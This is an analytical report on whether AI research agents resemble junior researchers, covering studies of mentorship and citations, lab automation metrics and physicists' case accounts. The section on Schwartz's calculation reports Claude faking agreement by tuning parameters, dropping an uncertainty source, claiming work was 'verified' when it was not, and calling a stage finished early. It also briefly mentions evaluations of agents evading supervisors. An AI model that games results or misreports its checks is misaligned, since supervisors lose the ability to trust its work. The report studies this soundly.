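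Kellogg Insight, a magazine about research at Northwestern University's business school, reports that Uzzi thinks the mentors pass on tacit knowledge, and do so best face to face. If they mainly taught their subject, the argument goes, the protégés who stayed closest to it would have done best. The magazine's article, which *the essence of excellent mentorship* (Roberto, 2020) quotes, says that mentees pick up how their mentors think of research questions and how they brainstorm. This is only indirect support for the idea that people learn taste by apprenticeship, because Uzzi and his colleagues inferred it from the pattern of careers and did not observe the mentoring itself.

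There are other explanations. Outstanding scientists attract ambitious students and can choose among them, and matching can only account for differences that appear in the records. A famous mentor can also create opportunities for students and nominate them for prizes. Students who already have good taste are probably the ones who find their own topics, in which case the mentor deserves less credit for their originality.

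Other research on mentors has the same difficulty:

- Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, studied 18,856 researchers, mostly in biomedical science, who had trained as both graduate students and postdocs. The mentors they had as postdocs contributed more to their success than the mentors they had as graduate students. It could be that people learn most about judgment after the PhD. But a professor hiring a postdoc can look at a publication record, so the better mentors may simply be better at picking people who were going to succeed.
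- NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, summarises a paper by Xing, Ma, Fan, Sinatra and Zeng on the size of research groups. Scientists who trained in a big group did very well if they stayed in science, but they were less likely to stay, especially if their mentor was very productive. Anyone who looks only at the survivors will think that big groups teach better than they do.
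- Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, traced over 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry. Students with several supervisors did better than students with one. When the supervisors came from different intellectual backgrounds, their students were more likely to do very well and also more likely to have no students of their own. Wuestman and colleagues call this a high-risk, high-gain strategy, because combining unrelated expertise often fails.

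Wuestman and colleagues measured a scientist's success by how many PhD students the scientist later supervised. Malmgren (2010), in *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, used the same kind of count for thousands of mathematicians over several centuries to study whether protégés acquire their mentors' skill at mentoring. Such counts are easy to make and cover very large numbers of people, but they are a poor measure of research judgment because a mathematician can have thirty students by working at a large university.

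### Whether senior researchers predict results better

Forecasting is a more direct test. If judgment keeps improving with experience, professors should be better than junior academics at predicting the results of experiments.

In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked academic experts and nonexperts to forecast the results of an experiment in which people did a real task for pay. The experiment had 15 versions, which differed in the pay per unit of work or in other motivation. Experts with more citations or a higher academic rank were no more accurate than the others, and neither field nor experience with this kind of experiment made a difference. Forecasters' effort, confidence and ability, as measured during the exercise, did predict their accuracy to some extent.

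In DellaVigna and Pope's study, the experts as a group predicted the size of the effects better than the nonexperts did, but they were no better at ranking the 15 versions. This weakens the case that seniority brings research taste, because choosing an experiment is mostly a matter of ranking. A researcher with time to test two of fifteen ideas needs to know which two are the most promising more than how large their effects will be.

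Averaging helped far more than seniority did. The average of the experts' forecasts was close to the actual results and beat 96% of the individual forecasters, because individuals err in different directions and many of their errors cancel out. Lewis Goldberg found in 1970 that much of a single person's judgment is noise of this kind. As Kahneman and Klein describe it, he had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, then fitted a simple equation to each clinician's judgments. The equations were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, because they applied the same rule every time. A researcher could choose projects better just by becoming more consistent.

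DellaVigna and Pope ran a single experiment in one field, and a professor's experience may help more in areas where she has worked for twenty years. The forecasters also did not have to think of an experiment themselves. Another possibility is that judgment grows mostly before people become academics. If so, academics of different ranks would forecast about equally well, and experts would have a small advantage over nonexperts, which is roughly what DellaVigna and Pope reported.

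### Whether a scientist's impact grows over a career

In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) studied the publication records of 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years. They counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years, then looked at where each physicist's most-cited paper fell in the sequence of his or her publications.

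A scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be any of their papers, from first to last, which Sinatra and colleagues call the *random-impact rule*. Frank Wilczek won the Nobel Prize for his first paper, while John Fenn did his prizewinning work late in life, after Yale had forced him to retire. Scientists tend to publish their most-cited paper in the first twenty years of their careers because they publish most then. Sinatra and colleagues found the same pattern when they shuffled the order of each scientist's papers.

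Sinatra and colleagues also found that the most successful scientists' papers were cited more, on average, in later years. Although this growth looks like maturing judgment, they conclude that rising productivity can account for it without any increase in ability. These scientists were publishing more, and because a few papers get enormous numbers of citations, a year with more papers is more likely to include one of them. Shuffling the papers reproduced the growth too.

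Scientists are not all equal, however. If every paper were a draw from the same lottery, a scientist's best paper would tell you nothing about the rest, and in fact scientists with one very highly cited paper tend to have well-cited papers in general. To explain this, Sinatra and colleagues gave each scientist a personal multiplier, called *Q*. The formula is

citations after ten years = *Q* × *p*

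where *p* is the luck of the particular project and *Q* stays the same from paper to paper. To calculate a scientist's *Q*, they averaged the logarithms of the citation counts of all their papers, subtracted the average logarithm of *p* (about 0.92), and reversed the logarithm. A physicist whose typical paper gets 10 citations has a *Q* of about 4. One whose typical paper gets 3 has a *Q* of about 1.2, and one whose typical paper gets 25 has a *Q* of about 10.

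Luck varies more than *Q* does. Based on the spreads Sinatra and colleagues estimate, a paper with luck one standard deviation above average gets about 2.6 times as many citations as an average one, while a scientist with a *Q* one standard deviation above average gets about 1.6 times as many. But because *Q* stays the same while luck changes with each paper, the effect of *Q* accumulates over a career. Among physicists who write 100 papers, one with a *Q* of 1.2 can expect about 30 citations for their best paper, and one with a *Q* of 10 can expect about 250.

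*Q* did not grow over the scientists' careers. Sinatra and colleagues calculated *Q* separately for the first and second halves of the work of the 823 scientists with at least 50 papers. For 95% of them, the difference was no larger than random shuffling would produce. *Q* also fluctuated within careers without any systematic trend. If *Q* measures the ability to turn ideas into influential work, the physicists generally did not get better at this over their careers.

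### What flat careers can hide

The test is weak for any one person. A scientist with 50 papers has 25 in each half, and citations vary so much that the typical paper in the second half could get about 70% more than the typical paper in the first, and the difference could still be due to chance. If most scientists had improved by close to that much, the whole group would have shown a trend. But some could have improved a good deal while others got worse, as Feldon and colleagues found among PhD students.

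*Q* also combines taste with everything else that persists. A scientist who always picks better questions gets more citations on every paper, and the formula counts whatever is the same on every paper as *Q*. So although every scientist in the model draws projects from the same pool of luck, this doesn't imply that all scientists are equally good at choosing questions. The model cannot separate good taste from good execution, and it would not show taste improving while something else, such as time spent in the laboratory, declined.

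Early papers are also a problem because they often answer a question that the student's supervisor chose. Later the scientist chooses the questions alone and supervises students in turn. If citations stay level through this change, the scientist's own judgment may have improved a lot, because the scientist now makes choices that the supervisor used to make. Sinatra and colleagues found that *Q* hardly changed when they divided credit among coauthors in different ways and when they left out individual collaborators. But those checks were about who deserves the citations, and the records do not show who thought of the question.

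Citations can also reward things unrelated to a scientist's ability. Sinatra and colleagues say they don't know how far *Q* depends on a person's education, institution or gender, and that the mathematics would be the same if it reflected them. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026), which applies the same ideas to software developers, repeats this warning and adds that in experiments with cultural markets, social influence separated success from quality. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that *Q* may not be needed. In its model, scientists cite a few papers at random and copy some of those papers' references, so papers that already have citations collect more. The original version of this model could not explain why some people consistently write highly cited papers, but according to the paper, an upgraded version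 could.

If that is right, a constant *Q* is weak evidence that judgment is constant, and differences in citations are poor evidence that some scientists have better judgment than others. But the copying model shows only that such differences could arise without talent. The forecasting results are a separate reason to doubt that judgment grows with seniority.

*Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) argues that the *Q* model describes differences between scientists well but cannot capture how impact changes within a career. Many people produce their best work in a streak. These streaks begin at random points in a career, so they do not seem to result from accumulated experience, but they tend to follow a period of exploration. A researcher who tries several directions and then settles on one could be using judgment that a career average would not show.

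Incentives can also affect when good work appears. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) compared the timing of scientists' most-cited papers within 11-year periods of their careers with the timing after random shuffling. The random-impact rule held for the wider population of researchers with similar careers and for every group except professors on the path to tenure, the permanent appointment that American universities offer after a trial period. Professors facing a tenure decision have a strong reason to time their work around it, so a change in when their best work appears need not mean that their judgment changed.

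Career records hardly cover the years when someone is an intern or a student, which is their most important limitation for the comparison with interns. Sinatra and colleagues need about 20 papers to estimate a scientist's *Q* to within 10%, and most PhD students finish with far fewer. The physicists in their main sample, about 1% of the 236,884 in the database, had also stayed at least twenty years in a profession that most people leave early. Sinatra and colleagues found the same patterns with looser criteria, but they acknowledge that their data do not include young scientists who left early after publishing only a few papers.

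Judgment could therefore grow quickly during the doctorate and the first years after it, then level off before the career data become informative. This would fit the gap between professors and undergraduates in Schunn and Anderson's study. It would also fit the amount of feedback researchers get, since they learn quickly from small experiments at first and finish few additional projects in later years. But this is a guess. Testing it would require giving the same people the same kind of choice between research ideas several times, from the start of graduate school until well into their careers, and then waiting to see which ideas worked.

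## How have AI companies measured whether a model matches a junior researcher?

AI companies have measured how much work their staff hand to models, asked staff whether a model could replace a new colleague, and estimated how much AI speeds up research. None of these methods directly compares models with a group of junior researchers on the same assignments. The results give some support to the claim that agents work at a junior researcher's level, but much less to the claims that they have a junior's mix of skills or will mature as juniors do.

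### OpenAI's automated intern

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of having an automated research intern. Its definition covers clearly specified tasks that people direct, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days, and does not refer to what interns can do. The bar is higher than the name suggests in one respect, because many interns would probably need weeks to do what a skilled researcher can do in a few days, but it is also lower because someone else defines every task, while a good human intern often helps work out what the project should be.

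Gear Live, a technology site, observed in *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. Outsiders could hardly have taken the measurements, which depend on private records of OpenAI's staff at work. But a company that writes its own definition can also adjust it to fit what it has built, and there is a slight hint of this in the wording. Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, reported in March that OpenAI was aiming for an "autonomous" intern. By September the intern was described as "automated" and working "under human direction". Only one adjective changed, though, and the assistant that Altman first promised would also have taken direction.

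Most of OpenAI's evidence is about how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August, the median researcher's agent use was worth more than $600 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and each of the heaviest tenth of users exceeded $7,000 a day. OpenAI also reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so four agents running for six hours each add up to three agent-workdays. As eWeek notes, this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. It counts running time whether or not researchers use the results.

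Success rates are better evidence. OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether agents succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. From January to July, success rates generally rose in several groups. But over the latest six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention.

That last figure doesn't show whether agents need more or less help than human interns. Supervisors also step in when an intern spends a day on something difficult, and OpenAI did not report how often. An intervention could be anything from telling the agent to carry on to rescuing a failing task. Four to eight hours is also at most one working day, whereas the definition of the intern mentions tasks that take a few days.

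OpenAI also scored only the tasks whose outcomes it could determine. Tasks with a measurable target are much more likely to have a clear outcome than open questions, so the success rates probably describe the kind of work that suits agents best. Researchers choose which tasks to give agents, too. If they learned during the spring which tasks agents usually fail at and stopped assigning them, the success rate would have risen even if the agents had not improved.

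In a less formal observation, OpenAI reported that fewer researchers were going to colleagues for help with broken experiments. Attendance at several teams' office hours fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Questions in a main support channel also fell, and colleagues said that agents were excellent at this sort of troubleshooting. In a laboratory, more experienced people such as postdocs usually give juniors this help, so on this one task, agents at OpenAI have taken over the senior colleague's role.

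### Anthropic's entry-level researcher

Anthropic used a more demanding standard, which required a model to be able to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Under the company's safety policy, a model that met this standard would have needed stricter safeguards. The standard covers a whole job, including unexpected problems, while OpenAI's definition covers only tasks that have already been specified. The remote-work condition presumably excludes physical work.

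Tests of research skill have not stayed useful for long. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of CORE-Bench, in which a model has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. Outside evaluators Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

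By the time Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6, it had exhausted most of its own autonomy tests, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Anthropic showed the questions to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, whose *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* gives the fullest account of the survey.

The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. Eleven of the sixteen respondents chose the lowest option. Anthropic contacted the other five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different standard, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. One of the five never answered the question directly. The other fifteen respondents all eventually gave the model less than a 50% chance, and Anthropic reported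 that no participant believed it met the threshold.

METR had several objections:

- The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all sixteen people had privately thought the chance was 45%, the result would have looked like unanimous reassurance. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1%", or letting people write any percentage.
- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a more capable model. Someone who had set the bar too high by mistake never got a second chance to answer. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the follow-ups, but it saw only summaries of them.
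- The survey's title and introduction told staff that it would help to decide whether the stricter safeguards applied, and a label above the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".
- METR had run randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity. They left it sceptical that people can judge AI's effect on their own work.

The last objection resembles a finding from the studies of students, in which mentors' impressions of students' skills usually disagreed with independent scores. Anthropic's staff had an even harder job than the mentors, since they had to imagine how a model would do with better tools in three months.

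METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, but mostly for reasons other than the survey. METR's own evaluations suggested the same, and after months of public use there was no credible report of the model automating a scientific field that matters for risk. The survey's answer was therefore probably right, even though the method was poor.

METR raised a more basic objection to using a junior researcher as the standard. It pointed out that AI could take over all of the execution, including engineering, running experiments and analysing results, while people still set the overall direction. Such a system could make AI progress enormously faster without meeting a threshold based on replacing an entry-level researcher, because it would lack research judgment.

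### Measuring speed instead of replacement

By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes alongside its models, included estimates of how much faster its models were improving. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic estimated the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and at about 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5.

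The most detailed outside estimate is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR worked on it from August to late October, with access to internal data and interviews. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On the benchmark index Anthropic uses, the speed-up was 1.9 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with great uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

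These estimates are far below what staff report about their own output. The aggregator gentic.news reports that Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March 2026 and that the median respondent estimated producing about four times their normal output with Claude Mythos Preview. Some later estimates in informal polls on the company's Slack reached 12 times. METR treated the Slack polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess that AI helps about as much as if the same people worked 1.55 times as fast.

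Staff may honestly report a much larger speedup than their projects achieve. Suppose a project takes ten days, with five spent on coding and analysis that agents can speed up and five on waiting for computers, arguing about results and deciding what to do next. If agents make the coding and analysis four times as fast, the project takes 6.25 days, which is 1.6 times as fast overall. If they make that work 12 times as fast, the project takes about 5.4 days, or 1.8 times as fast. The project can't become twice as fast unless the other five days also get shorter. A researcher who thinks of her work as mostly coding could still report a gain of 12 times.

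OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out when a model needs stronger safeguards, also includes a threshold of this type, the "High" level for AI self-improvement. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches this level if it has as much effect as giving every OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. A mid-career engineer is well above an intern, but the threshold is defined by the effect on researchers, so a model could reach it without resembling an engineer. For example, hundreds of agents that each fixed one kind of bug might help as much as one experienced colleague.

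We can therefore learn little from speed estimates about what any one agent is like. Anthropic's researchers did tell METR that their work advances mainly with help from AI, not through fully autonomous AI contributions. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view as being that AI cannot yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model. This is consistent with an agent that executes well but lacks direction, and also with one that fails at the hardest engineering.

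Outsiders cannot properly check the estimates, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to verify, but said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could help others go faster. METR also warned that the benchmark index consists of tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement.

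Companies also had a good deal of control over earlier outside assessments. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and described how they used AI. Each company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the release of its information. METR assessed whether agents could start running without people's knowledge or permission. That is a different kind of independence from choosing what to research, since an agent could evade its supervisors without knowing which experiments are worth doing.

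### What "leads" means in Anthropic's index

Anthropic's most direct measure of who does the work is the R&D Automation Index, a prototype it published in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. At level 3, AI collaborates with people, and at level 4, Claude "leads" the work. At level 5, an AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development was at level 4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or higher, and none was at level 5.

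"Leads" is an odd word for Anthropic's level 4, in which an AI does most of a task while a person supervises. A professor hopes for about the same from a good second-year student. OpenAI's "intern" describes nearly the same arrangement but sounds much more junior. News coverage can make the difference seem bigger. Shirin Ghaffary's report for Bloomberg appeared under the headline *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, which a reader could easily take to mean that Claude chooses the research.

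Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models as the raters. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. A model might rate the work of similar models too generously. The records could also mislead a fair rater, because an agent leaves a trace of every command it runs, while two people who decide over lunch to drop a project may leave none. If so, the index would undercount human judgment in particular.

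The index also depends on how a company's staff use its models. Staff who trust agents will give them high-level requests, while staff who don't will give the same model detailed instructions, which moves the work down to level 3. Some of the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months could reflect new habits, although staff probably changed their habits because the models improved.

A single percentage also doesn't show which tasks the agents lead. Two laboratories could both score 26%, one because its agents lead nearly all of the monitoring and much of the coding but none of the decisions, and the other because its agents lead about a quarter of the work in each of Epoch AI's six phases. Only the first laboratory's agents would have the profile that people associate with interns.

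Agents are also supervised differently from interns. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at once on its most-used internal platform in August. One automated system examines their actions before they happen, and another flags about 100,000 records of their activity each week for further automated review, about 50 of which reach a person. Besides these safety checks, researchers look at the work they have asked for. But nobody could read everything 30,000 agents write, as someone with three interns can, so supervising the agents must often mean checking only the result.

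### Testing the three claims

| Measure | Level | Profile | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agent-workdays | None; they measure running time | None | None |
| OpenAI's success and intervention rates | Some support on well-defined tasks of up to a day, but no figures for human interns | Little; OpenAI sorted tasks by length, not by the skill they needed | Little; models and researchers' habits both changed |
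| Anthropic's survey of 16 staff | Weak evidence that Opus 4.6 was below an entry-level researcher | None; one answer covered the whole job | None; the three months were for people to improve the software |
| Estimates of faster progress | Little; many narrow tools could have the same effect | None | None; they describe the company's pace |
| Anthropic's R&D Automation Index | Some support on how much of a task staff hand over | Possible, if Anthropic compares results task by task | Little; it compares different months, with different models |
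| OpenAI's mid-career engineer standard | Indirect; it concerns the effect on researchers | None | None |

The claim that AI matches a junior researcher's level has its strongest support here, but the same systems score above an intern on some measures and below an entry-level employee on others. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the first kind of measure covers tasks that someone has already defined and the second covers a whole job. An agent that is excellent at defined tasks and poor at the rest of the job would produce both results.

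The most useful evidence on the profile claim comes from details that the companies mentioned in passing. OpenAI's researchers set priorities and judge which results to pursue, as supervisors of interns do, but they also ask agents for technical help that an intern would have to get from someone else. Neither company published scores for the skills that students were slow to develop in the studies, such as choosing data that would answer a question or noticing an alternative explanation.

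Anthropic's index rose between February and August, but the company released new models in that period, so the rise cannot show that any one model improved with experience. To measure that kind of growth, a company would have to keep one model in place, give it feedback on its work for several months, and check whether it made better choices on similar problems later.

A fair test of a model's overall level and its particular strengths and weaknesses would also be fairly cheap for these companies. They could give a dozen new interns and an agent the same assignments, including some with no clear goal, and record how much of a supervisor's time each one used. Raters who did not know who had done the work could then score each skill separately, as Timmerman and colleagues did with research proposals. Without such a test, a company's claim that its model has reached the level of an intern depends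 mainly on how the company defines "intern".

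## Where does a closely supervised agent resemble a graduate student, and where does it not?

Scientists who closely supervised agents in late 2025 and 2026 found that the agents, like students, often did not know which checks a result needed and kept pursuing a wrong approach. Unlike most students, the agents could usually fix a mistake within minutes of being told about it, and they sometimes reported checks they had never done.

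A supervisor who reads every draft can see what kind of mistakes an agent makes, which company statistics on usage and speed cannot show. But each account is one supervisor's report of a single case, so the specific mistakes it describes are more useful as evidence than its overall verdict.

### Schwartz's second-year project

Schwartz (2026) describes in *Vibe physics* how he supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation in the last two weeks of December 2025. He is a Harvard physicist who works on quantum field theory, the theory of how particles interact.

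One supervisor grades research by the year of graduate school in which his students usually do it. First-year students take courses. Second-year work is mostly execution. Students get a well-defined project that is sure to succeed, often a follow-up to an earlier study, so that the supervisor can see where they go wrong. Research judgment comes in from the third year, when students choose their own direction, decide which approximations matter, and sometimes discover that the original question was a mistake.

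Schwartz chose a second-year problem because models could already do the coursework, and because a model that failed at this stage would certainly fail at the next. That reasoning works for students, who progress through the stages in order. Applying it to models assumes that they gain abilities in the same order, which is part of the claim that their profile resembles a student's.

The problem concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles when an electron and a positron collide. Three particles can give a value of at most 3/4, which they reach when they fly apart with equal energies at 120 degrees to one another. A higher value needs a fourth particle. The simplest approximation therefore drops to zero at 3/4, and the next one rises towards infinity just above it. Physicists get a sensible prediction by adding up the terms that cause this from every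 level of approximation, a method called resummation. According to the finished paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (Schwartz, 2026), Schwartz and two colleagues had already done this for two other measures of shape, so the project was a typical follow-up.

Every leading model had failed to produce the whole paper from a single prompt. Schwartz wanted to know whether the kind of instructions he would give a talented second-year student would work better, so he limited himself to typing text. He did not edit files or paste in his own calculations, though he could paste in work he had obtained from other models in the same way.

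Claude, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.0 each proposed a plan. Schwartz had the models merge the proposals, and Claude divided the result into 102 tasks in seven stages. It wrote a summary of each task to a file, because models handle material they can look up better than material they must keep in context. Claude worked through the stages in about two and a half hours, although it reported that the first was finished after doing only seven of its 14 tasks. By the end of the third day there was a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references. It looked professional, but Schwartz found problems when he read it closely. The paper went through 110 drafts in all.

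### Which mistakes a student would make

The most serious mistake was in the central formula, and every later calculation depended on it. The formula splits the prediction into factors for the violent collision, the narrow jets of particles and the low-energy radiation. Claude had carried it over from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz did not notice at first and needed hours to be sure. He then told Claude that its treatment of the jets was wrong and that it had to derive a new factor from first principles. Claude corrected the formula and redid the later work.

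He doesn't say whether a student would have made this mistake, but it seems likely. Borrowing a formula from the previous paper is the obvious way to start a follow-up, and an expert missed the error. Claude also assumed that low-energy radiation raises the C-parameter proportionally, when the relationship is quadratic. That assumption works for thrust, one of the measures in the earlier work, so this error may also have come from borrowing.

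Like a student, Claude also lacked the judgment to know which checks to make. Schwartz had to take it through the standard ones in his field, and each exposed bugs, "just as they would with a student". But Claude was far better at carrying out the checks. A student who did not know how to do them might need two weeks for each, while Claude understood a short instruction and did each in about five minutes, roughly a thousand times faster in working hours.

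Other mistakes look less like a student's. When the theory and the simulation disagreed, Claude adjusted parameters until the plots matched, without fixing the underlying error. Schwartz also asked for an uncertainty band that combined three standard sources. Claude dropped one because it seemed too large, then altered the curve to make it smoother, and the resulting plot looked excellent.

Schwartz writes that Claude "faked results, hoping I wouldn't notice", but his account doesn't show that Claude hoped this, since a system that tends to produce whatever looks like success would do the same. He concedes that he would have had to check everything in a student's first project too, but says that no student would have given him a complete draft after three days and called it perfect. A student might well be tempted to tidy up a plot, but most would know that silently removing an inconvenient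 source of uncertainty is close to misconduct, and would be afraid of getting caught.

The clearest difference is that Claude falsely reported checking its work, writing "verified" when it had verified nothing. When Schwartz asked it to confirm that its formulas agreed with simpler known results, it produced documents containing coefficients that were not in the paper. It also tended to stop checking after finding one error, so he had to keep asking until it found no more. Students bluff too, but a student who has been caught once has a strong reason not to do it again. Schwartz added rules about honesty to the project's standing instructions, but they helped only a little.

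He also asked GPT and Gemini to check Claude's work. Agreement among all three was a good sign, but in a few places they all missed the same terms, and none could handle one standard convention for removing infinities. A supervisor who relies on other models to check the work will miss the mistakes they all make.

### What "second-year level" means

Schwartz estimates that the project would have taken one to two years with a second-year student, or three to five months if he had worked alone without AI. With Claude it took two weeks. By his estimates, that is about 6.5 to 11 times faster than working alone, which puts his claim of a tenfold acceleration near the top of the range, and 26 to 52 times faster than working with a student.

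These estimates also imply that a real second-year student would have slowed Schwartz down. Professors accept this because they are training someone. Schwartz got nothing out of training the agent, so one that was like a second-year student in every respect would have been a burden to him. "Second-year level" can therefore only describe the difficulty of the problem, not how useful the agent is.

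In *AI and the practice of theoretical physics* (Natelson, 2026), a reply to the essay, the physicist Douglas Natelson points out that Schwartz is "not exactly unbiased", since he published the essay on Anthropic's website and recommended the company's subscription. Natelson also reports that a colleague found such tools much less effective on little-explored problems. One of Natelson's readers asked how many problems Schwartz had tried before one worked. Schwartz doesn't answer that in the essay, but he is frank about Claude's faults. He says he picked a calculation he was confident he could do himself, and his success depended on being able to recognise a wrong answer.

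He concludes that models reached the first-year level around August 2025 and the second-year level by December, and he extrapolates this trend to PhD or postdoc level by March 2027. He thinks they are "profoundly creative" but lack taste, meaning they have no sense of which paths will be fruitful before trying them.

Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking in a personal capacity, disagreed with Schwartz, whom he followed at a conference in March. *Is 'vibe physics' the future?* (Chua, 2026) reports Ginsberg's argument that language models give the consensus answer to hard questions, whereas physicists are at their best when they give a different one. On that view, the models do lack creativity. The panel that followed used "taste", "creativity" and "asking good questions" almost interchangeably, which makes the dispute hard to settle.

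The December project cannot settle it either, because Schwartz chose the question and Claude never had to judge whether it was worth asking. Most of the faults he lists concern other parts of research judgment, such as knowing what evidence would settle a point and when to stop checking. Others are failures of execution, such as going back to textbook conventions after he had told Claude to use different ones. He may be right about taste, but he seems to base that view on his wider experience with models.

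### A calculation that failed and a chapter that took two hours

Jacques Distler, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, had a much worse experience. He and Andreas Karch were working on a project that required them to evaluate a set of Feynman diagrams, the pictures physicists use to organise calculations about particles. Karch tried to get Claude to do it. In a comment on his post *Code*, Distler (2026) calls the results "nothing short of hopeless", although software packages have been able to do such calculations for decades, "as can any 2nd year graduate student". He decided to do the whole calculation himself.

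Distler gives no details of the prompts or of the model Karch used, so the failure may be due as much to the coaching as to Claude. Schwartz had also failed when he asked for everything at once. But his success took two weeks of constant correction, and few supervisors would put that much work into a routine calculation. By that standard, the two physicists had fairly similar experiences.

Distler is far more impressed by Claude Code as a programmer. He used Opus 4.7 to modernise two pieces of software that had extensive tests, and calls Claude "unfathomably good" at generating code. But it could go badly wrong where no test existed. In one case, the program needed a copy of some text that it could modify, which a one-word command would normally create. Claude instead used a command that converts text between character encodings, which produced a copy but failed on unusual symbols. A novice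 programmer might also choose the wrong command, but probably not such a roundabout one.

In the same month the mathematician Timothy Gowers had the opposite experience, which he describes in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (Gowers, 2026). He gave the model open problems about sums of whole numbers. Adding the members of a set of *k* numbers together *h* at a time, in every possible way, gives a certain number of different totals. Gowers asked how large the numbers in the set must be to produce every possible count of totals. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had an argument using numbers that grew exponentially with *k*. In under two hours ChatGPT reduced this to polynomial growth, which is far slower. Gowers judged the result to be "a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD".

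Rajagopal, who checked the proof and thought it almost certainly correct, wrote that he would have been proud to come up with its main idea after a week or two of thought. This comparison is better than most because it comes from a student who had worked on the same problem. But the proof followed the structure of Rajagopal's own. Gowers says that he himself contributed no mathematics, while Rajagopal recalls asking the model, through Gowers, whether sets with a particular property existed. If Rajagopal's recollection is right, a person supplied at least part of the right question.

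Gowers also doubts that the result would carry over to parts of mathematics where people start from a set of ideas and explore where they lead. That work requires telling interesting observations from uninteresting ones, and he doesn't know how good models would be at it. Quanta Magazine makes a bolder claim, suggesting that models arguably "finished graduate school" when they solved more than half of the ten research-level questions in First Proof, a February 2026 challenge.

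A human student who could write Gowers's chapter could learn to do Distler's calculation in a few weeks. The two cases involved models from different companies, so they don't prove that one system is this uneven, but they do show that rating an agent by graduate year gives a supervisor little idea of how it will do on the next task.

### Thirty-three sessions on the wrong design

*Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) gives a more systematic record of one project. Nguyen, a cosmologist at the University of Tokyo, supervised Claude Code over 12 working days and 57 sessions while it wrote a program that predicts how galaxies cluster. An established program already did this calculation, so the agent could check its results against that program's.

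Nguyen recorded 15 problems and credits the agent with resolving ten by itself. Most were errors in units, formulas or coefficients that showed up as soon as the numbers didn't match. One of the ten listed in the appendix is the agent's introduction of a faulty patch, so nine is a fairer figure.

For 33 sessions, the agent worked on a design that could not succeed. It had found both of the methods in the established program and chosen the simpler one. That method assumes that blurring in the pattern of galaxies is the same in every direction, but the motion of galaxies along our line of sight makes the blurring vary with direction. Errors in the affected results ranged from 8% to 86%, and each adjustment that improved one result made another worse. When Nguyen asked the agent to reconsider whether its design could represent the physics at all, it reaffirmed the design and kept adjusting coefficients.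 After Nguyen suggested that the blurring depends on direction, the agent rebuilt the calculation in a single session, and the errors fell to 1–2%.

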